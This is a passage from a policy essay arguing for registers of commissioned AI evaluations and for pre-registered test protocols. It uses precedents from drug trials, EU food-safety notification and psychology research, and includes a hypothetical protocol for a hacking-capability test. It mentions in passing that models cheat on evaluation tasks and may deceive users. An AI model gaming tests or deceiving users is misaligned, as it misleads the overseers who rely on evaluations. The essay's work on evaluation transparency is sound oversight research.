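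The share of unsuccessful trials that were reported faithfully rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 11% is the follow-up's count of 4 of 37; the 2008 figures give 3 of 36, or 8%.) The inflation of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It fell less in relative terms, from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs also had a weaker effect in the FDA's data. The inflation disappeared when the researchers kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses did well in trials, so there was less to hide.

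The follow-up's list of trials allows a cruder test of registration. Eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials have a public registry number. Six of those eight had faithful articles, and the other two were the pair in the combined analysis. Of the seven without a number, one had a faithful article and six had none. We would expect this pattern if registration makes a result harder to hide. But five of the seven were trials of a single drug, vilazodone, so decisions about that drug could account for most of the difference. Turner and colleagues think the new policies probably played a major part in the improvement, but concede that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway.

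Trial registers are a less encouraging precedent on enforcement. American regulators had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected, and many journals that claimed to require advance registration still published trials without it. The jump in registrations after the journals' announcement suggests that a condition applicants face immediately may work better than an uncollected fine.

### Europe's rule for food safety studies

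The European Union goes further than the FDA in one respect, by asking the laboratory as well as the company to report studies. Companies need a scientific opinion from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before they can sell certain products, such as new food ingredients and additives. The company pays for the safety studies, so it could commission several and submit only the best. EFSA wants to know about all of them so that applicants submit everything relevant.

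*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) requires a company to notify EFSA of each study it commissions for an application, giving the study's title, scope, laboratory, and start and planned completion dates. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the study and name the company that ordered it. Laboratories elsewhere have this duty only where an international agreement provides for it, so a company can avoid the second check by using a laboratory that no such agreement covers.

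EFSA can then compare the notifications with the application in both directions:

- If the application relies on a study that nobody notified, it is invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can notify the study late and reapply, but EFSA will not start checking the new application until six months after the notification.
- If the application omits a study that someone did notify, it is again invalid without a good reason. The company must submit the missing study, and the six months run from then.

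If EFSA notices an omission only during its full assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after it has all the data. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would cut the delay for failing to notify from six months to three, according to the Spanish biotechnology association AseBio (2026).

A company may also withdraw a study from the database if it gives a justification, as EFSA's *The novel food application process* (2025) explains. A similar rule would be useful for AI because an evaluation that ended early would still leave a dated entry and a stated reason. The same guidance lets companies use studies from before late March 2021 without notification, so for some years an applicant could still choose among old studies that EFSA did not know about.

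### What the notifications have shown

The system received 1,956 notifications for new applications in less than nine months, according to Paoletti's *Update on the Implementation of the Transparency Regulation* (2021).

The notification requirement also caused many applications to fail. An early count by the trade site Meat-Milk covered 51 applications for novel foods, which are foods new to the European market. Nine had passed EFSA's first check and ten had failed it, all ten because of notification. Almagro and Gosálbez (2023) write in *Novel Foods* that EFSA had terminated more than half of new applications for breaches of the regulation. That fits the ten failures in 19 completed checks, but it would misdescribe the full set of 51 applications.

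Most of these failures seem to have come from confusion about what counted as a study. Almost 60% of terminations involved stability tests, and over 60% involved analyses of composition or physical properties; an application could fail on both. EFSA later clarified that companies must notify stability studies but not routine analyses of composition, which meant that some companies had lost months over tests they didn't need to notify.

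Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025) analysed 292 applications submitted between 2018 and 2024 in *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*. Press accounts of the study, including one from Protein Production Technology, report that 30 were rejected under the regulation, and AgFunderNews' *EU novel food delays* reports an average delay of 10.6 months. In FEFANA's *Open industry letter on better EFSA performance* (2025), producers complained that notifying studies was a disproportionate burden, especially for small firms.

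All these figures count procedural failures, so they don't show how many unfavourable studies the rule brought to light, or how many companies submitted a bad result because they knew the laboratory had already reported the study. Even a large effect of the second kind wouldn't show up in EFSA's statistics, since an application with every study attached looks like any other. The European rule is therefore good evidence that two-sided reporting can work administratively, but its evidence on how much selection such reporting prevents is weak.

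An AI register should define narrowly which assessments must be registered. A rule covering "any outside testing" would include a consultant's afternoon of informal red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave). The trigger suggested for the disclosure rule, first access under an agreement, is easier to apply. Late entries should also carry a lighter penalty than missing ones. Ten months is a long time for a food company, and an AI model may not stay at the frontier that long.

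The second lesson is that EFSA's penalty works because a company can't sell the product without the agency's opinion, whereas AI developers can mostly release models without anyone's permission. Evaluators could instead copy the medical journals and refuse to start work, or to let a developer quote their findings in a system card, until the engagement has a register number. As with the AEF-1 conditions, this would work better if several evaluators adopted it together.

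### Estimating engagements from two lists

When both sides report, the gaps between their lists also give a rough estimate of how many engagements neither has reported. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing a first catch and then counting the marked fish in a second.

Suppose developers list 40 engagements in a year, evaluators list 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The developers have therefore listed 24 of the 30 engagements that we know about from evaluators, or 80%. If they have listed 80% of all engagements, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

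40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50.

The two lists together name 46 different engagements (40 + 30 − 24), so the estimate implies that four more appear on neither. The numbers are small enough that, even allowing only for chance, the true total could be anywhere from 46 to about 55.

The method assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make an engagement more likely to be missing from the other. This is doubtful for AI evaluations, because a single confidentiality clause can stop both parties from disclosing an engagement. Suppose there were 60 engagements, and contracts kept ten of them off both lists. The lists would still have 40 and 30 entries with 24 in common, so the estimate would still be 50. The ten secret engagements may be the ones readers most want to know about, if developers insist on the strictest secrecy where they expect the worst results.

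A milder version of the problem arises even without secret contracts. If both sides tend to list routine tests and forget or delay sensitive ones, their lists will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will again be too low. So in most realistic cases, 50 is better read as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high if the register's keeper fails to match two filings for the same project because the developer uses its internal name and the evaluator uses a codename. Four missed matches would cut the overlap from 24 to 20 and raise the estimate from 50 to 60. A shared number for each engagement, issued when the first party files, would prevent most of these mistakes.

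The keeper can also simply follow up on mismatches between the lists, which requires no assumptions about the missing engagements. Six engagements appear only on the evaluators' list, so the keeper can ask those developers why they didn't report them. Sixteen appear only on the developers' list. If most of those involve one evaluator, it may have signed unusually restrictive contracts, or it may handle its paperwork poorly.

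### Using the denominator

A meaningful publication rate counts only engagements that have produced findings. Suppose that, of the 46 known engagements, six are still under way and four ended without a finding. Evaluators or developers have published findings from 26 of the remaining 36, a rate of 72%. Dividing by all 46 would give 57% and make developers look more secretive than they are.

Suppose 20 of the 26 published findings are favourable to the developer, or 77%, which is the only figure a reader has without a register. A register would show that there are ten more findings, so the true share must lie between 56% (20 of 36, if all ten are unfavourable) and 83% (30 of 36, if all ten are favourable). If the four engagements that neither side listed also produced one finding each, the range widens to between 50% and 85%.

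The range includes 77%, so the register alone can't show that developers are withholding poor results. The ten findings might be unpublished for a legitimate reason such as security, or because an evaluator is short of staff. In the antidepressant data, 22 of the 23 unpublished trials were unsuccessful, so an unpublished trial almost always meant a poor result. But Turner and colleagues could say so only because the FDA had the results. An AI register that recorded only which engagements took place would identify the missing reports but not their contents.

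Requiring evaluators to also deposit a short statement of their findings with the keeper, even under seal, would help a great deal. The keeper could then publish only the number of the ten that were unfavourable. It could also check the published reports against the deposits, which would catch cases like the 11 misleading articles.

A register could also provide the median time from the end of testing to publication, or the number of evaluations each model version went through before one was published. Breakdowns by developer would be unreliable when based on few evaluations. In the older antidepressant data, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from 0% for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, with an average of only about six trials per drug. For a developer with three engagements a year, one late report could lower the published share from 100% to 67%.

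### Confidentiality and three designs for a register

Evaluators take care to hide the information that a register would hold. METR tells only the researchers directly involved whose unreleased model they are testing and when the testing is scheduled. Staff refer to each such model by an animal codename like "playful-panda" and call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both people in the conversation know which company it is.

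In its policy, METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, since this reveals information by exclusion. A public register updated in real time would reveal the same information about every developer. If it showed an open METR entry for one company and none for its rival, competitors could infer that the first had a model nearly ready and the second did not.

There are at least three ways to protect this information.

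| Design | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Every entry, with names, after a set period or event | Customers may choose a model before the entry appears |
| List held by a regulator | Whatever the regulator releases | Readers depend on the regulator's competence and willingness to publish |
| Published totals | The number of engagements started, finished and published | Readers can't tell which developers are withholding results |

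A register can delay publication and still keep its main advantage, which is that someone files the entry before the result exists, as long as the keeper holds a dated copy. EFSA, for example, receives notifications at the start but publishes them only after it has received an application and decided what to disclose. If the company never applies, the notification is never published. An AI register could avoid that gap by limiting the delay to a fixed period, such as the one year suggested for the disclosure rule.

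Developers must be able to trust whoever holds confidential filings with their release plans. A regulator can also demand explanations and compare sealed findings with published ones, which a website can't do. But a regulator's knowledge doesn't automatically help anyone else. The FDA, for example, held the antidepressant results for years while doctors read the journals. A legal duty to publish on a set date would be safer than leaving release to an agency's discretion, because the American testing centre is close to the White House and was reportedly told to stop publishing.

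Where there is no suitable regulator, an evaluator could publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed entry. This is a string of characters computed from the text (plus some random characters, to prevent guessing) that doesn't reveal the text. When the evaluator later opens the entry, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Readers could also count the entries that the evaluator never opened. Neither check would work if the evaluator never published a fingerprint.

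Publishing only totals would protect developers best and would probably meet the least resistance. Totals would show the scale of the practice, which is valuable because outsiders have almost no idea of it. But readers still wouldn't know which developers had results, so developers could withhold bad ones without readers being able to tell, as in Jung and Kwon's model. Totals can also reveal who commissioned an assessment. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a jump in the monthly count while one of them is known to be finishing a model would identify that company. Publishing every six months would reduce this risk.

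The designs are easy to combine. A regulator or other neutral keeper could take entries from both sides before testing starts, publish totals twice a year, and make each named entry public when the model goes on sale or after a year. Developers would keep their release plans private while they mattered commercially, and the length of the delay would be known.

### Proposals for tracking AI audits

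*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for an independent analysis of the quantity and quality of audits and make the assessments public. Measuring the quantity would require counting unpublished audits too, which would take something like a register or the voluntary cooperation of auditors and the companies they audit.

The recommendation is weaker than a register because an analyst who collects audits after the fact can miss those that developers abandoned, and because funding from AI companies would make the analyst dependent on the firms whose audits it counts. But the proposal also covers quality, which a list of engagements can't measure. Even if all the listed evaluations are published, they might all be superficial.

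The same paper proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies. It would be well placed to keep a register, because it could make filing a condition of accreditation and withdraw accreditation from auditors that failed to file. This sanction against evaluators would work even if developers didn't need permission to release a model.

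*Frontier AI Auditing* would also let companies publish summaries or redacted reports while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full text. A register entry could still tell the public that a full report exists and when the auditor finished it. Until someone sets up a body to keep such a register, the nearest substitutes are the lists that METR and Apollo Research keep of their own work. If developers published lists of the assessments they commissioned, the public could compare them with the evaluators' lists.

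## Pre-registering an evaluation before its results are known

A complete register would show that an evaluation took place, but the evaluator could still decide which results to emphasise after seeing them. The misleading antidepressant journal articles, for example, reported trials that the FDA knew about. Pre-registration addresses this problem by having the evaluator record, before any results exist, what it will measure, how it will analyse the data, and what result would count as a failure.

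### What each record can reveal

The two remedies expose different kinds of selection.

| Choice | Register of assessments | Pre-registered protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Lists every evaluator the developer engaged | Reveals little, since each protocol covers one evaluator's work |
| Test | Gives only the broad scope | Exposes planned tests that are missing from the report |
| Model version | Names the version tested | Exposes a switch to another version after the plan |
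| Findings in the report | Shows only whether a report appeared | Exposes missing or demoted measures |
| Release date | Shows how long a result stayed unpublished | Exposes a missed publication date |

Neither record shows the choices made before it was created. A developer could run a test privately, see that its model does well, and then commission an outsider to pre-register the same test. The protocol would be genuine, but the developer would already have a good idea of the result.

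Fixing the analysis in advance can make a falsely reassuring result much less likely. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to score a hacking test, and each has a 20% chance of making a dangerous model look safe. An evaluator that commits to one method keeps the chance of this error at 20%. If it tries all five and reports the most reassuring result, the chance rises to 67%, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be smaller.

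### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publication, and registration required them to name their main outcome.

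Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, about the same share as before 2000. This shows how much a free choice of outcome could have helped the earlier researchers, though it doesn't prove that they switched outcomes.

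The before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely explanation for the drop. But routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more directly involved in the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the change.

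In their list of trials, the earlier ones more often judged a treatment by a bodily measurement, such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve than survival. But among trials that judged it mainly by illness or death, successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The funding dates weaken the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when the public register opened, so many of them probably registered after they had begun.

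### Registered reports in psychology

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research plan and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data. The journal promises to publish whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, more than 300 journals now offer this format.

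Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary studies. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary studies.

Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or to repeat findings they doubt, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the format. Still, a success rate of 96% is suspicious in itself, because psychology studies have often been too small to detect real effects reliably and should fairly often fail to support even a true hypothesis.

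The evidence for ordinary pre-registration is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. On average, 69% of results were positive in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, but adjusting for this did not change the result.

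That study is also limited because it counted many results per article rather than only the first hypothesis, and because researchers who choose to pre-register may be unusually careful anyway. By contrast, *Study preregistration* found a large gap in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, with significant results for 16% of pre-registered hypotheses and 47% of the others. If psychic abilities don't exist, honest tests at the usual threshold should give significant results only about 5% of the time.

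One explanation for the different results in psychology is that a journal's promise to publish matters more than a pre-registered plan. A researcher who pre-registers a study and gets a dull result may never publish it, whereas a journal agrees to publish a registered report before the results are known. For AI evaluations, this suggests that a developer should agree to publication when the evaluator finalizes the protocol. OpenAI's published contract terms instead give the company a say in publication after the text is written.

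### Researchers who change their stated outcomes

Pre-registration also needs someone to compare the report with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 against their plans, and found discrepancies in 58. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 outcomes that were not in the plans and not labelled as new.

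The researchers counted a change as correct reporting if the article declared it. They sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter, although all five had endorsed the reporting guidelines that the articles broke.

Changing an outcome doesn't always make a result look better. An earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, covered 27 studies of changed outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of the studies also included data on statistical significance, and in those the changes favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they couldn't see every outcome the researchers had measured.

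Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to check each trial, much less than the weeks an AI evaluation can take. The keeper of a register could do the checking.

### A specimen protocol for an AI evaluation

OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the claim under test, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks on the result's validity. An evaluator could specify most of these before running the evaluation. The following protocol is for a hypothetical test of hacking ability.

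| Item | What the evaluator commits to |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the model can break into well-defended networks when a skilled user gives it good tools |
| Model version | Snapshot 7, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with safeguards off |
| Tests | 40 private tasks with five attempts at each; one success solves the task |
| Tool access | A command line and standard security software, with no internet connection |
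| Effort to draw out abilities | Two weeks of improving the prompts and software on separate practice tasks, then 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Threshold | The model has the capability if it solves eight or more tasks |
| Cheating and faulty tasks | Reviewers who don't know the running total rule on each case; the report gives totals with cheating counted as failure and as success |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 attempts; if a security incident ends the test early, publish the partial results |
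| Publication | The developer agrees in advance, subject to security redactions; the report appears within 30 days of the model going on sale or one year after testing starts, whichever is earlier |

How an evaluator treats cheating can change the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without a rule for this, the evaluator could choose between the figures after seeing them all.

Pre-registering the stopping rule also prevents an evaluator from deciding when to stop after seeing results. In a standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, checking the results at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises that risk to about 14%.

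A pre-registered test can still be a poor one. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier work so that the model could keep using it. A protocol that committed the evaluator to software without this feature would understate the model's ability, even if the evaluator followed it exactly. The specimen therefore gives the evaluator two weeks to improve the software on practice tasks before the real test begins.

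### How a reader would detect a deviation

Suppose the report states that the model solved six of 32 tasks, below the threshold of eight. A reader who has the protocol can see that eight planned tasks are missing, and that the model would have reached the threshold if it had solved any two of them. Without the protocol, the reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The evaluator may have a good explanation, such as missing files that made the eight tasks impossible to solve. The evaluator should then report the change, the reason for it, who made the decision, and whether they had seen the results.

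*IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models leave out important medical information, includes a table comparing the registered analyses with those actually run. For one hypothesis, the researchers had planned to exclude empty answers but instead scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as harmful omissions. The table shows that five of the six models, all but GPT-5.2, would have met the criterion under the original plan. Readers who disagree with the change can therefore still see the registered result. The table also lists a planned check that the researchers skipped.

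A protocol can't expose every deviation. If the evaluator ran the whole test twice and published only the second run, the report might still match the plan. The developer's usage records could reveal the extra run, since the specimen allows at most 20 billion tokens for the main test, but the developer might be the one that wanted it.

### Red-teaming without a fixed script

Experts who search for weaknesses in a model follow up whatever they find, so they can't list every attack in advance. They can still pre-register who will take part, how long they will search, what access they will have and what will count as a successful attack.

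These commitments matter most when the experts find nothing. One working attack proves that the safeguards can fail, however the experts found it. A report that they found nothing in three weeks is more convincing if they had committed in advance to search for three weeks, because otherwise the developer could have ended the search while they still had no successful attack.

Evaluators can also label exploratory findings separately. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which studies damage by AI agents, fixed its criteria before the researchers queried the models they had set aside for the main test. Under the plan, any later work on frontier models would count as exploratory. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported the results in full, but left them out of the main totals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends presenting all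 work that was not pre-registered as exploratory or preliminary.

This answers the objection well, as long as the label describes how a finding arose and not how serious it is. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss a dangerous attack as "merely exploratory". To test a claim about frequency, such as how often a model deceives its users, the evaluator can follow an exploratory finding with a pre-registered test on new cases.

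### Models that change during testing

SecureBio tries to test versions as close as possible to the one customers will get, but a developer may change even a late version before release.

A protocol can specify which changes the evaluator will accept. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies of a language model tuned for research on ageing, allowed one change of computer hardware and driver before the main run. The researchers used that allowance, and any later change would have stopped the run. An evaluator could similarly accept a minor software fix but require a full retest if the developer retrained the model.

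For larger changes, the evaluator can amend the protocol and keep the original. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under such a rule. If the researchers found a flaw after running experiments, they would issue a new version of the plan and flag the deviation in any results that relied on it. Readers could then see both plans.

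*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. It recommends stating the conditions under which a finding holds and withdrawing the finding when they no longer apply. A protocol could set those conditions before anyone knows whether the finding is favorable.

New models can also make pre-registration more credible. Researchers who use AI models to label data may adjust the prompts until they get the answer they want. To mitigate this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the complete procedure and then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't out when they register, they can't adjust the prompts to suit it.

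Thomas and colleagues tested this with 11 set-ups on two tasks where the true answer was known. In one task, the models had to say whether peer reviews from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, were written by AI. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other. When they then followed their own protocol, six of the seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model did not do so on the next eligible one, Grok 4.20.

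This method suits commissioned evaluations less well, because a developer may know a lot about its own next model. But an evaluator could adapt it by registering the evaluation protocol before the developer finishes training, when the developer has had less opportunity to learn which tests the model passes.

### Protocols that developers could train against

If an evaluator publishes its test questions in advance, developers can train their models on the answers. An evaluator can avoid this with a sealed protocol, depositing the full text with an outside archive that records the time and making the text public after the test. *What Does a Harness Repair?* did this through the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. The researchers registered the plan for their fourth study there in November 2026 under an embargo, which they lifted when they posted the results.

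An outside record of the pre-registration date is important because without one, readers have to trust the researchers about what they knew and when. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), for example, acknowledges that outsiders can't audit the internal timestamps on its hypotheses.

Sealing protocols creates a new opportunity for selection, because an evaluator could deposit five with different thresholds and open only the one that gave the answer it wanted. A register could prevent this by numbering each engagement, accepting only one protocol for each, and dating any amendments.

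Sealing the questions also can't hide them from a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because the developer may see each question as the evaluator submits it. The first result would still be sound if the developer hadn't seen the questions before the test, but a retest would need new ones. The evaluator can publish the number of tasks, the budget and the threshold without revealing the questions.

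### Proposals and early uses in AI

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal. Evaluators set their goals, design the test and plan the work, then pre-register the evaluation before running it. They can revise the plan but must document and justify the changes. Carro and colleagues suggest that the protocol could form part of an evaluation contract, which would apply it to commissioned work. They also criticise recent system cards for giving very little information about whether developers ran other benchmarks and left them out.

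Other proposals would encourage pre-registration through academic standards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends that conferences and journals require or encourage it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) counts missing pre-registration and disclosure as a failure of transparency, even in an otherwise well-designed study.

Researchers already pre-register AI evaluations, though some do so after the work has begun. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) was registered in May, with a disclosure that the researchers had already seen one model's overall scores on two benchmarks. For one experiment in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), the registration lists three training runs from before the plan was final and ten from after. A late registration protects less than an early one, but readers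 can at least see from these disclosures which results could have influenced the plan.

These studies show that pre-registration is practical in AI research. None of them was a commissioned test of an unreleased frontier model, so they do not show that developers would accept a binding promise to publish.

### Why reporting checklists are not enough

Reporting checklists can resemble pre-registration because they cover many of the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the number of test questions, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the uncertainty in the results. They also report what evidence would overturn the conclusions, and whether the evaluator pre-registered those conditions.

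McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself. Such a checklist can still expose some selection. For example, a report that follows STREAM states which safeguards were active, so it would reveal that a developer had tested only with safeguards on.

*Audit Cards* (2025) asks for more context, including who the auditors are, what access they had and who reviewed their work. It warns that even rigorous evaluations may be of little use if developers report them selectively, and finds that most existing reports leave out important context.

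But a checklist applies only to published reports. If a developer commissioned three biology evaluations and released only the most reassuring one, that report could still satisfy every item.
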